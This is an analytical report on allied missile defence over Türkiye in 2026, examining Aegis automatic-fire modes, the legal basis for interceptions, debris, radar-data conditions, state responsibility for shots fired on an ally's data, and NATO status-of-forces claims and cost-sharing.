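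The missiles gave allies a reason to pool more authority. According to LB.ua's summary of a Politico report, the missiles made the talks on national limits more urgent before the Ankara summit. One proposal would have formally joined NATO's missile defences to the fighter patrols.

An agreement to fire also depends on having a ship within range, and no published agreement guarantees Türkiye one. The destroyers protect Israel as well as NATO territory, and late in July Grynkewich warned the Pentagon that he did not have enough of them. Without another destroyer, he wrote, he would have to put the defence of the American homeland ahead of Israel's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. general warns Pentagon he lacks sufficient forces to protect Israel* (2026). Two of the five destroyers that operate from Rota were in the Mediterranean that week, and the other three were in port.

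### How a crew can set Aegis

Navy Times (2025) calls Aegis "an automated naval weapons system", but the crew chooses how much to automate. Before an operation, they enter rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. Each pairs conditions, such as a track's speed, height, course and identity, with an action. The action may be an alert, a recommendation to fire or a launch.

Aegis can run semi-automatically, but its most automatic setting, Auto-Special, allows human-supervised autonomous engagement of any track that meets the conditions. A separate key switch blocks every launch until someone turns it, so a captain can prepare Auto-Special without letting the ship fire. The captain can also limit Auto-Special to one kind of threat.

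The switch is useful, but using it could repeat the mistake that killed Lieutenant White in 2003. If a false track already meets an Auto-Special rule, turning the key has the same effect as bringing the Patriot launchers near Karbala to ready. Whoever turns it needs to know which rules are active and which tracks meet them.

Public descriptions of Auto-Special mostly concern aircraft and missiles attacking the ship itself, and do not make clear whether crews may use it for SM-3 shots at ballistic missiles hundreds of kilometres away. The American directive on autonomous weapons would probably exempt supervised automatic fire from senior review when it defends İncirlik, but perhaps not when it defends the nearby city of Adana.

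In O'Donnell's account, people identified the missile, confirmed its path and launched the interceptor. A press officer could describe a supervised automatic launch in the same words. But the crew had perhaps three minutes to deal with one missile, so they did not need automatic fire.

### Permission to shoot without Article 5

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the alliance did not plan to trigger the article (Al-Monitor, 2026), and Hegseth also saw no reason to. NATO sources told Euronews that there was no sign of Türkiye starting formal proceedings (*NATO intercepts a second Iranian missile in Turkish airspace*).

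The legal permission for the shots did not come from Article 5, which is a promise of help between allies. Türkiye may stop a missile in its own airspace and invite allies to do so for it. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, states may also defend another state against an armed attack if it asks them to. The United States could also argue that, because it was already fighting Iran, it could treat an Iranian missile as an enemy weapon wherever it was heading.

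The legal basis for destroying the same missile can depend on who fires. A Spanish Patriot crew at İncirlik would rely on Türkiye's consent or request, because Spain was not at war with Iran. The crew of an American destroyer could rely on that too, or on the United States' own war with Iran. Türkiye was trying to mediate in that war, which gave it a reason to prefer the alliance explanation. CSIS's *The NATO Ankara Summit* makes the related point that European help during the war, including missile defence, rested on "sovereign consent" and not on any alliance obligation.

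The missile's intended target matters more for retaliation than for interception. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because the evidence did not show that Iran had aimed specifically at the United States. If the missile of 4 March was heading for Cyprus and strayed, Türkiye could still shoot it down but would have a weak case for striking back.

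### Other countries' airspace, and where the pieces land

The first missile flew over Iraq and Syria, neither of which is a NATO member. A state controls the airspace above its territory but not outer space, and no treaty defines the boundary between them. Many lawyers and engineers use 100 km. If an SM-3 hits its target well above that height, the collision itself doesn't need the permission of the country underneath.

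The interceptor's climb and the falling debris are harder to justify. A destroyer can fire from international waters without a host's permission, but Aegis Ashore and the Patriot batteries fire from an ally's soil under agreements with that ally. Türkiye can consent to interceptors over its own land but not over Syria's. A government whose interceptor crossed Syrian airspace, or dropped a motor there, could plead necessity, arguing that it had no other way to avert a grave and imminent danger. The conditions for this plea are strict, and the government might still owe compensation for debris.

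Crews can only partly choose where debris falls. An interceptor drops its spent motors along its own path whether or not it hits, which explains the SM-3 motor in Dörtyol. Fragments of the missile mostly continue in the direction it was already going, and the collision pushes some of them sideways. Without air resistance, a fragment lands off course by roughly

sideways speed × time left before impact

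A fragment thrown off course at 200 metres per second moves 12 km if the missile is hit one minute before impact and 60 km if it is hit five minutes before. These distances ignore the air, which slows fragments and burns up many of the lighter ones. An early interception therefore spreads the debris thinly over a large area, possibly including a third country, and leaves time for another shot. A late one keeps most of the debris near where the missile would have hit, often a base with people around it.

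If both reports of 9 March are right, debris from a single engagement fell in Gaziantep and Diyarbakır, about 270 km apart. Governments that agree to let a ship fire accept that debris will fall in places they can predict only roughly.

### Conditions on the Turkish radar's data

The Turkish government has long faced accusations at home that Kürecik helps protect Israel from Iran. The Turkish Foreign Ministry answered that allies share the information among themselves and that the system cannot protect a country outside NATO. Daily Sabah's *Turkey* (2014) reported the same position that July. In June 2025, while Israel and Iran were at war, Ankara repeated that only NATO allies receive the data (Nazli, 2025, *Ankara denies Nato radar site in Turkey feeds Israel data*).

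Mustafa Enes Esen, a former Turkish diplomat, told Turkish Minute that Türkiye had demanded political assurances to this effect. Such assurances are not necessarily treaty terms, and the public has not seen their wording. Outsiders can hardly check where the data goes because the NATO and American missile defence networks overlap.

The condition could mean two things. If it only bars allies from passing Kürecik's tracks to Israel, an American destroyer could receive a track and use it to shoot down a missile aimed at Tel Aviv. If the data may serve only the defence of NATO members, that shot would break the condition even though the data stayed within the alliance.

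The same ships help defend both Israel and Türkiye. The Oscar Austin was one of five destroyers that the US Navy sent to help defend Israel in June 2025, nine months before its reported shot over Türkiye. A crew that sees a Kürecik radar track on one mission can't easily ignore it on the other.

Timing makes the stricter version nearly unworkable. While a missile's motor is still burning, nobody can reliably predict whether it will land in Türkiye, Cyprus or Israel, so the radar has to send the track before anyone knows whether the missile is headed for a NATO member. The allies could delete or withhold the track once the predicted impact point lies outside NATO, but by then the ship may be tracking the missile with its own radar. Ankara could also insist on a log of which units received each track and what they fired at, so that it could at least check afterwards.

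### Is this the easiest case for automatic fire?

The case in favour is strong. A ballistic missile has nobody aboard, so the German constitutional bar on killing innocent passengers does not apply. It flies far higher and several times faster than any airliner, which makes the two hard to confuse. An SM-3 also seeks its target above the atmosphere, where there are no aircraft, so one launched at a false track could not shoot down a friendly aircraft. A Patriot, which intercepts at lower altitudes, still could, as happened to Lieutenant White's F/A-18.

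Even when the identification is correct, firing may not be wise. Suppose a warhead would kill an average of 20 people in a city district, and falling interceptor parts would kill 0.1. Leaving other factors aside, firing saves lives whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.5%. If the missile is heading for empty fields, where it would kill an average of 0.05 people, firing does more harm than good even when the threat is certain. A rule that permits automatic fire at "ballistic missiles" treats both situations alike unless it also takes into account the predicted impact point and the area where the interceptor's motors will fall.

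A track may also be a real missile that nobody aimed at the country it is approaching. On the morning of 7 July, shortly before the Ankara summit, a Russian anti-aircraft missile went off course and triggered an air alert across Türkiye, according to BlackSeaNews' *Spiegel*. Shooting down such a missile may be sensible, but if an automatic system also labelled it an attack, ministers could choose the wrong response.

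The strongest reason for automatic fire is that many missiles may arrive at once. If each order took 30 seconds, one operator could deal with only seven missiles in the 210 seconds available. This reason does not apply to the four missiles over Türkiye, which came on four separate days.

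## Legal responsibility for firing on another country's data: the Hawija strike and air defence

No court appears to have ruled on who is legally responsible when one ally's air defence weapon fires based on another ally's data. The best-documented precedent is an air strike on a ground target. In June 2015 the Dutch air force relied on American intelligence to bomb a site in the Iraqi city of Hawija, and the explosion killed dozens of civilians. Officers had approved the strike beforehand and pilots released the bombs, so it involved no automatic fire. The case is relevant because the Netherlands attacked a target that it could not check for itself.

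### Hawija: a strike on partner intelligence

On the night of 2 June, two Dutch F-16s hit a workshop where the Islamic State (ISIS) built vehicle bombs. The explosives inside blew up and wrecked much of the surrounding district. At least 70 civilians died, according to NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths*. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did research in the city, puts the number at 85 or more in *Committee Sorgdrager*. The public did not learn of the Dutch role until journalists reported it in October 2019.

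An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, delivered its findings on 27 January 2025 (Netherlands Ministry of Defence, 2025). The Americans and their closest intelligence partners chose and developed targets, then passed them to other coalition members to strike. A Dutch red-card holder at the coalition's air operations centre could refuse any target. But the commission found that the Netherlands had posted neither an intelligence officer nor a legal adviser there, although the Americans had listed both posts and Denmark had filled them (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2025). Ministers later told parliament that the red-card holder had consulted a legal adviser about Hawija, but the commission found that this had not happened.

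The CIA had confirmed from four human sources that the site was a bomb factory, and had also noted the risk to neighbouring homes. The Dutch officers never saw that remark, and the Americans blacked it out of the investigation report they sent to The Hague in January 2016. The commission rejected the suggestion that anyone had deliberately kept it from the Dutch, since coalitions routinely restrict such material. An ally acting in good faith can therefore still leave out crucial information.

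Ministers had also assured parliament that the pilot or the red-card holder could call off a strike until the last moment. The commission found that this did not work as a check on this kind of planned mission. The pilots released their weapons from far away and at night, and could not see enough to judge the risk. The red-card holder could watch live but would not normally intervene at that stage. A Patriot operator with a stop button but no independent view of the sky is in much the same position.

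Eleven survivors and relatives have sued the Dutch state, according to *Victims of Hawija airstrike Iraq sue Dutch State*, a notice by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. The state argued that its forces could not have known the bombs would hit civilians. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Hawija case* reports that in January 2024 the district court in The Hague told the state to explain that claim and produce documents. The case was still pending on 13 July 2026, according to an internal note of the Ministerie van Defensie (2026).

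The Dutch government holds that the strike was lawful and that the Netherlands is therefore "responsible but not liable" for its effects (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2026). In January 2026 the defence minister had apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence" (Shafaq News, *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*). The apology is compatible with the government's view because the law of war does not treat every mistake as a breach.

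### What a force must check before it fires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. The protocol counts acts of violence in defence as attacks, so the rule can cover an interceptor launch. For a battery in automatic mode, the people who "plan or decide" include the commander who authorised that mode, the officer who selected it and the operator who lets it run.

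Several states, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, declared when they joined the protocol that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Most of the protocol's rules on attacks protect civilians on land, so they apply awkwardly to airliners. For operations in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", a slightly less demanding standard than feasibility, according to the Red Cross's commentary. The difference is probably small, since customary law separately protects civil aircraft.

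No treaty specifies how far a state may rely on an ally's identification of a target. The Dutch defence ministry gave the most detailed official answer in its inquiry into another strike on a ground target. On 22 March 2016 Dutch F-16s bombed a building on the university campus in Mosul that coalition intelligence described as part of an ISIS headquarters. The building was very probably an apartment block, and seven civilians from two families died.

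*Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) concluded that the target had been lawful on the information available beforehand, though with hindsight nobody should have selected it. Coalition members may start by assuming that shared intelligence is correct, because a coalition could not function if every member verified everything. But the last entry about the building dated from 1 February, 50 days before the strike. Although this was within the coalition's limit, the inquiry held that a state must judge the age of its information case by case, especially when a building is a target only because of how the enemy is using it. The inquiry did not blame the red-card holder, but it said the Netherlands should have thought about this earlier, so that it could consider caveats or extra conditions.

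Just Security points out that these were the ministry's own staff, and a court might be less lenient. The ministry apologised to the families on 25 March 2026 and offered compensation, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul* (2026).

The Mosul strike is a closer parallel to air defence than the Hawija strike. In Hawija the Americans had identified the target correctly, but the planners underestimated what would happen when it exploded. In Mosul the identification of the building was wrong. A hostile label on a track can be wrong in the same way, and it can also go out of date in seconds.

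A battery has a reasonable case for relying on an ally's label if the ally's data is usually good, the label is recent, nothing on the battery's own screens contradicts it and there is no time for another check. If any of these conditions is missing, the reliance is harder to defend.

Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state can violate the right to life even when the person who fired is blameless, a distinction that suits cases involving shared data. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), British soldiers had shot three IRA members in Gibraltar because their superiors had wrongly told them that the three could set off a car bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had made too little allowance for their intelligence being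 wrong.

In July 2025 the same court held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, according to SBS's *Europees Hof* (2025). The missile crew had most likely mistaken the aircraft for a military one, but that belief did not excuse the failure to identify the target properly.

The law leaves less room for mistakes in peacetime. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and human rights law allows lethal force only when absolutely necessary.

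### Whose act is it?

Before asking whether a shot broke the law, lawyers have to decide which state or organisation it is attributed to. They usually start with two sets of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, one from 2001 on the responsibility of states and one from 2011 on that of international organisations. Neither is a treaty, but courts treat much of the 2001 set as customary law.

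| Rule | What it provides | Example in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| States, Article 4 | A state answers for its own organs, including its armed forces | A battery's crew |
| States, Article 6 | If a state places an organ at another state's disposal, and the organ exercises that state's authority, the other state answers | A lent battery that takes orders only from its host |
| States, Article 7 | A state answers even if its organ exceeds its authority or disobeys orders | A crew that ignores a national caveat |
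| States, Article 16 | A state answers for helping another's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would be wrongful for it too | Supplying tracks |
| States, Article 47 | If several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may pursue each of them, but may not recover more than its loss | A battery that two states run together |
| Organisations, Article 7 | An organisation answers for what a lent organ does if it has effective control over that conduct | NATO and a national battery |

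Effective control means factual control over the particular conduct, so the label on the mission doesn't determine who is responsible. The European Court of Human Rights has not always applied this test. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), an unexploded cluster bomblet in Kosovo had gone off, killing a boy and seriously injuring his brother. Their father said French troops should have cleared or marked the site. The court found that the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the NATO-led force and its mission, so it attributed the conduct to the UN and refused to hear the complaints. Many lawyers objected that this made it too easy for states to avoid responsibility, because the Security Council was not directing anyone on the ground.

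*Al-Jedda* (2011) reached the opposite result. British troops had held a man in Basra without charge for more than three years, and Britain argued that the detention was the UN's act. The court found that the Security Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over those troops, and held Britain responsible.

*Jaloud* (2014) concerned a passenger who died when a Dutch officer fired on a car at a checkpoint in Iraq. The Dutch soldiers served in a division under British command. The court held that they were not "at the disposal" of Britain or any other power, because the Netherlands had kept full command. It then found that the Dutch investigation of the death had been inadequate.

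Dutch judges have taken a similar approach. In 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that the same conduct can be attributed to both a state and an international organisation. In a related case, *Mothers of Srebrenica against the State* (2014), the Hague district court (Rechtbank Den Haag) held the Netherlands liable for some acts of its UN peacekeepers in 1995. The Supreme Court later narrowed that liability.

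NATO governments also keep full command of the forces they lend, so after *Jaloud* a government would find it difficult to shift responsibility for a battery's mistake to a NATO headquarters.

### An airliner over state C

In a hypothetical case, A, B and C are NATO members at war with an outside enemy. A's radar network wrongly labels an airliner as hostile, and the track goes to B's air defence battery in C. The battery is set to fire automatically at tracks labelled hostile while an operator watches. A NATO commander has approved that mode for the sector, and B's government allows it. The battery fires, the operator does not intervene, and everyone aboard the airliner dies.

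The crew are an organ of State B, and they put the battery into the mode in which it fired. The shot is therefore B's conduct, even though software determined when the battery fired.

Was it also a breach? Suppose the airliner was 90 km away when the label arrived, flying straight at the battery at 250 metres per second. With an interceptor that flies at 1 km per second and has to hit the target at least 15 km out, the formula used earlier for Patriot gives

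(90 − 15)/0.25 − 15/1 = 285 seconds

Nearly five minutes was enough time to check for a civilian transponder reply, notice that the track was at an airliner's height and call air traffic control. The automatic mode fired at once, leaving that time unused. B would therefore struggle to show that it had done everything feasible, or taken all reasonable precautions.

B's best defence would be that it faced a mass raid. If forty hostile tracks had appeared together, the operator would have had about seven seconds for each. But the decision to allow automatic fire at everything labelled hostile was made earlier, without time pressure. Unless C had told everyone that the airspace was closed, that decision was probably unreasonable and B is probably still in breach, because airliners were using the airspace and the battery could have limited automatic fire to ballistic missiles.

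**State A.** The label was A's conduct because A's people and equipment produced it, but the shot was not. Article 16 could make A responsible for assisting with the shot, but A thought the label was correct and so did not know that it was helping to destroy an airliner. A might also have breached its own duty to take "all reasonable precautions" in the air, which applies to every party to the conflict, including those that don't fire. An honest software error in a well-maintained system probably would not breach that duty. No published agreement makes A guarantee that its tracks are accurate. A may therefore well owe nothing under international law, even though its mistake started the chain of events.

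State C let the battery operate on its territory, but that does not make the shot C's act. Under Article 6, the shot would be attributable to C only if B's crew had been working under C's exclusive direction, and they were not. C's consent also cannot excuse B, because C cannot waive the passengers' rights.

C is legally exposed because it controls the airspace. It must protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as feasible, which may mean closing air routes. After MH17 was shot down, the Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace over its eastern regions to civil traffic. C could be responsible if it kept its routes open beneath an automatic battery's line of fire or failed to pass on the airliner's flight plan.

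NATO is responsible for its commander's own orders, including the approval of automatic mode. The shot itself would be attributable to NATO only if its headquarters had effective control over the firing, and here the headquarters supervised in general terms while B's crew ran the battery. If the commander had ordered that particular launch, the case for effective control would be much stronger, and the shot might then be attributable to both NATO and B.

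Even a strong case against NATO would have no obvious court to hear it. Customary law binds the alliance, but NATO isn't a party to Additional Protocol I or the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a claim against it. A court that returned to the reasoning in *Behrami* could attribute the shot to NATO and leave the families without a defendant.

Article 47 probably would not make A and B jointly responsible, because a bad label and a launch are separate acts, and each state would be responsible for its own. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships and for the deaths aboard, because it must have known about a minefield in its waters and gave no warning. The court did not have to establish who had laid the mines. How A and B would divide the cost is a separate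 question.

Changing a few facts alters the result.

*A knew its data was poor.* Suppose A's officers knew that their software had been swapping labels for a week, and told nobody. Article 16 still fits badly, because it generally requires knowledge of the circumstances of the wrongful act, and A knew only of a risk. It also requires B to have done something wrongful. If B reasonably trusted the label, there may be no wrongful act for A to have assisted, so A's silence could leave neither state responsible. *Corfu Channel* offers a better argument, by analogy, because A knew of a danger to others and failed to warn them. If A had warned B and B had kept firing automatically on the data, most of the responsibility would shift to B.

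If B had switched off the veto, the engagement would be fully autonomous, and B would have no way to cancel a mistaken attack, which Article 57 requires it to do. B could reply that the operator would not have noticed the error anyway. That might reduce what B owes, but it is a weak defence to the charge of failing to take precautions. If a crew member had disabled the veto against orders, B would still be responsible under Article 7 of the 2001 articles. The NATO commander who had approved supervised fire would be in a better legal position than before, unless he or she knew the veto was off.

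*B's own law forbade automatic fire.* International law decides for itself what counts as an internationally wrongful act, so breaking a national rule doesn't settle whether B committed one. The airliner's passengers could have had the same claim if B's parliament had allowed automatic mode. The ban would still help them in B's courts, where it might be enough to show that the shot was unlawful. It could also count against B elsewhere, since B had already decided that a human order for each shot was practicable. If the NATO commander had ordered automatic mode despite B's caveat, B would still be responsible for its crew, and NATO would be responsible for the order.

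### Does automation leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that somebody must be accountable for deaths in war. If a weapon makes its own choices, it is unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict them, or the commander, who did not make them. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

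Sparrow's argument mostly fails for states. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty, and it cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming the software, as the case of state B shows. Sparrow was also writing about weapons far less predictable than Patriot in automatic mode.

States may escape responsibility when the data was wrong but everyone was reasonably careful. This gap exists whether a person or an autonomous system decides to fire. People approved every step of the Hawija strike, and the Dutch government still denies liability.

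Individuals are harder to hold criminally responsible. The relevant war crime in the International Criminal Court's statute is *intentionally* attacking civilians, and a genuine mistake about the target normally rules out intent. Some tribunals have also accepted recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is not enough. An operator who trusted a wrong label for 25 seconds has almost certainly committed no war crime. The commander almost certainly hasn't either, because command responsibility generally requires a crime by subordinates.

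This is equally true of weapons that humans fire. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong address for the building they meant to hit. In 2000 a committee reviewing the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor said that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to prosecute senior leaders who had relied on another agency's mistaken information. Dutch prosecutors examined the Hawija strike and brought no charges.

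National law covers more conduct because it can punish negligence and breaches of duty, but prosecutions have had uneven results. After the two Black Hawks were shot down over Iraq in 1994, a US court-martial tried and acquitted one officer from the radar aircraft that supplied the air picture. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the downing of MH17. They did not have a soldier's legal right to take part in the fighting, so believing that the target was military would not have been a defence.

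Automation makes it harder to hold an individual responsible. When an operator orders a shot, investigators can ask what that person knew and whether firing was reckless. In automatic mode, the important choices are spread over several people and perhaps several years. These people include the engineers who wrote the criteria, the official who accepted A's data and the officer who allowed automatic fire near an air route, and each may have been only slightly careless. But they had time to think, so it is fairer to question them than an operator who had a few seconds. To make responsibility clear, a state could name, before deployment, the officer who answers for each of these choices.

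B would also need the evidence, which an ally may hold. In a case about a bombing in Chora, Afghanistan, the Rechtbank Den Haag (2022) rejected the Dutch state's claim that a walled compound was a military target, because the state's own logs did not support the claim. B might lose in the same way if it could not show why A had labelled the track hostile.

Getting that proof from A could be difficult. In the Hawija case, the Dutch minister asked for the US investigation reports, but the US defence secretary refused, saying the Netherlands lacked the right security clearances. In the Mosul inquiry, a coalition partner would release its footage only through a formal request for legal assistance in criminal matters. Even a state's own records can go missing. The Dutch military had said that its video of Hawija after the strike was overwritten the next day, but the video turned up at a military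 base in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report (Just Security, *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*, 2025).

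## Who pays when an allied shot causes damage

If an allied missile hits a house in a NATO country, the owner normally claims from that country's government, whichever ally fired. The government pays, then recovers most of the cost from that ally. This arrangement comes from the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, a 1951 treaty on forces stationed abroad, and does not require anyone to prove a breach of international law first. It largely stops applying in a major war, and it has no specific rule for a weapon that fires on another country's radar data.

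### Losses that governments absorb

Article VIII, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Status of Forces Agreement* (1951), first bars members from claiming against each other for damage to military property if the damage is connected with NATO's work. If a German battery on a NATO mission shot down a Dutch fighter over Lithuania, the Netherlands would have to pay for the replacement. The waiver contains no exception for gross negligence.

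Each government also waives its claims against other members for the death or injury of its own service members on duty. The waiver covers what the government could have claimed, such as the cost of a pension, and does not mention the family's claims. Whether the family could get anything from the host country would depend mainly on how that country treats claims over its own forces.

An arbitrator decides claims for damage to other state property, such as a ministry building, if the governments can't agree. The arbitrator must be a national of the receiving state who holds or has held high judicial office, and the decision binds both governments. A town's school counts as private property for this purpose, because the treaty does not treat local authorities' property as state property.

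### Splitting a bill of €1 million

Most people on the ground would claim under the third-party procedure. The receiving state handles their claims under the rules it applies to damage by its own armed forces, so a homeowner can go through local authorities and courts instead of suing a foreign air force. The receiving state pays in its own currency and proposes how to divide the cost. A sending state that doesn't reply within two months is treated as having accepted the division.

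When one sending state alone is responsible, it pays 75% and the receiving state 25%. The receiving state pays its quarter even if it did nothing wrong, which gives it a reason not to settle too generously with an ally's money. When several states are responsible, they pay equal shares. If the receiving state isn't one of them, it pays half as much as each sending state. With two sending states paying x each:

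x + x + x/2 = €1,000,000, so x = €400,000

| What happened | Sending state that fired | Second sending state | Receiving state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sending state alone is responsible | €750,000 | None | €250,000 |
| A sending state fired on another's bad track, and both are responsible | €400,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| A sending state fired on the receiving state's bad track, and both are responsible | €500,000 | None | €500,000 |
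| Two sending states fired, and nobody can tell whose missile did the damage | €400,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Two sending states and the receiving state fired, and nobody can tell whose missile did the damage | €333,333 | €333,333 | €333,333 |

The shares do not depend on how badly each state behaved. A government whose radar crew made a small mistake could pay as much as one whose battery crew ignored an obvious warning.

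The shares also affect whom each government would like to blame. If the track came from another sending state, holding that state responsible would save the shooter €350,000 and the receiving state €50,000. If the track came from the receiving state, admitting the mistake would double its bill. The receiving state proposes the division, so it may be tempted to leave out its own mistake. A sending state that objects has to negotiate and, if that fails, take the matter to the North Atlantic Council, where the allies' ambassadors meet. The treaty rules out an outside court.

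### Does a bad track count as causing the damage?

Article VIII covers "acts or omissions" that cause damage and does not limit them to the last one before the damage. A controller who labels an airliner hostile has contributed to the launch that follows, so the controller's country could be responsible even though it did not fire. That country could argue that the battery's crew was able to check the label and chose to rely on it.

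Who pays may depend as much on where the controller was sitting as on what the controller did. The third-party procedure deals with the conduct of a "force", which the treaty defines as military personnel on official duty in another member's territory, so a radar crew working in its own country isn't a force. The cost-sharing rule refers more broadly to "more than one State" being responsible, which could make that crew's country liable for a share. But the same rule then compares the receiving state's share with that of "each of the sending States", which suggests that only countries with forces on the spot would share the cost.

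In the previous section's hypothetical case, state A's radar network mislabelled an airliner and state B's battery shot it down over state C. If this had happened in peacetime while A's radar crew was at home, B would probably owe C 75% of what C paid the families, and A would owe nothing. If the label had come from A's radar aircraft flying over C, A would have had a force there, and B would have had a good argument that A and B should each owe 40%. No published award appears to have settled the point.

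Shooters can also fall outside the definition of a force. If the interceptor part that landed in Dörtyol in March 2026 had wrecked a shop, the crew of the US destroyer that reportedly fired it would probably not have counted as a force in Türkiye unless the ship was in Turkish waters. The Spanish Patriot crew at İncirlik clearly did count, although it had only detected and reported the Iranian missile. The United States and Türkiye could still agree to treat a claim over the destroyer's shot as if Article VIII applied.

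Staff at a NATO headquarters may also make the mistake. A 1952 protocol extends the claims rules to allied headquarters, and a military officer's error there is generally attributed to the officer's own country.

### War damage

Under Article XV, the agreement stays in force during hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, but its claims procedures for state property and third parties do not cover "war damage". The waivers between allies continue, so in a war with Russia they would still not bill each other for lost jets. But the owner of a ruined house could no longer use Article VIII and would have to rely on whatever national law provided for war victims.

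The agreement doesn't define war damage. An interceptor that misses a cruise missile and hits a block of flats probably causes war damage, but a military lorry that hits a parked car far from the fighting probably doesn't. Any member may suspend any part of the agreement in such a war by giving 60 days' notice.

The rules therefore help civilians most in peacetime incursions, when a pilot or operator usually has time to approve each shot, and least in a mass attack, when automatic fire is most likely.

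### The house at Wyryki

The drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 fell well short of such a war. On the night of 9–10 September, an object tore through the roof of a retired couple's house in the village of Wyryki-Wola, near the Belarusian and Ukrainian borders. The couple were unhurt.

Authorities first attributed the damage to the house to the drone incursion, according to RTÉ's *Polish missile likely damaged house during Russian incursion*. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita then reported that the cause was an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16, whose guidance had failed and whose warhead had not exploded, according to Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025). Polskie Radio's *Polish minister says Polish jet's missile likely struck house after drone incursions* (2025) reports that on 18 September the minister who coordinates the security services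 said everything indicated a missile from "our aircraft" and that the army would cover the damage.

Prosecutors in Lublin reached a different conclusion when they closed their investigation in 2026. They found that the missile was an AIM-9X Sidewinder from an F-35 and that the military had acted lawfully, according to Hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Both accounts involve a fighter pilot rather than automatic fire.

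The prosecutors' account changes who should pay. Poland's first three F-35s arrived in the country in May 2026, according to the Polish government's website (gov.pl, 2026), so the F-35 over Wyryki eight months earlier must have belonged to an ally. It was probably Dutch, since Dutch F-35s shot down drones over Poland that night. *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the Dutch jets probably used AIM-120s. That fits less well, but F-35s can carry both types, and the missile that hit the house may not have been one of those that brought down a drone.

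Suppose, for illustration, that the repairs cost €200,000. If a Polish jet had fired, Poland would pay all of it, because a country's forces at home are not a "force" under the treaty. If a Dutch jet fired, the Netherlands would owe €150,000 and Poland €50,000. If a Polish pilot had fired on a bad track from an allied radar crew stationed in Poland, and both countries were responsible, each would owe €100,000.

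Compensation depends on Polish rules about damage caused by Poland's own forces, so the prosecutors' finding that the shot was lawful doesn't decide the claim. If those rules require an unlawful act, the couple might lose in court, but the government could still settle, and the treaty makes the amount binding on the ally.

It is not publicly known whether Poland billed the ally, and its record of seeking reimbursement is poor. In its audit of the defence budget, *Wykonanie budżetu państwa w 2025 r. w części 29* (2026), Poland's state audit office (NIK) found that the commission for damage caused by foreign troops had not asked sending states to reimburse its costs and had been slow to tell them about new claims. Poland may have paid for damage from an ally's missile only because it never asked for reimbursement.

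Such claims could become more common. RUSI also lists an August 2026 breach of Romanian airspace in which a Spanish F/A-18 shot down a Russian drone. If the jet's missile had missed and hit a farm, Spain would have owed 75% of the claim.

### Why victims and manufacturers rarely meet in court

When no treaty procedure applies, victims can try suing the government that fired the weapon or the company that built it. In the United States, suits against either usually do not reach trial.

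The leading case concerns Iran Air flight 655, which USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 on its captain's order. Relatives sued the US government for negligence and several companies for alleged design defects in the ship's Aegis system. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The court held that judges could hear a claim for damages arising from a combat operation if Congress had allowed one. But the law that lets people sue the US government excludes claims from "combatant activities" in "time of war". The judges decided that "time of war" includes organised and significant fighting with another country's forces, even if war has not been declared. They thought Congress had not wanted sailors to worry about lawsuits in battle, and they saw little sense in compensating a few victims of carelessness when war harms so many people deliberately.

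The exclusion depended on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance", so the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. By that reasoning, the exclusion would probably still have applied if Aegis had been firing automatically under supervision, because the crew would still have been using its weapons to defend the ship.

The companies had no government immunity, so the court protected them on another ground. It held that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in an authorised operation. The judges added that a deliberate decision to shoot down a known airliner would have required different reasoning, since a design defect would not have been the cause.

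The US Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) has since weakened part of this protection. A Taliban operative working for a subcontractor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan and badly injured a soldier, who sued the main contractor for poor supervision. By six votes to three, the justices rejected a rule that had blocked nearly every such claim connected with combat. A contractor is protected when it follows the government's instructions, but not automatically when it departs from them.

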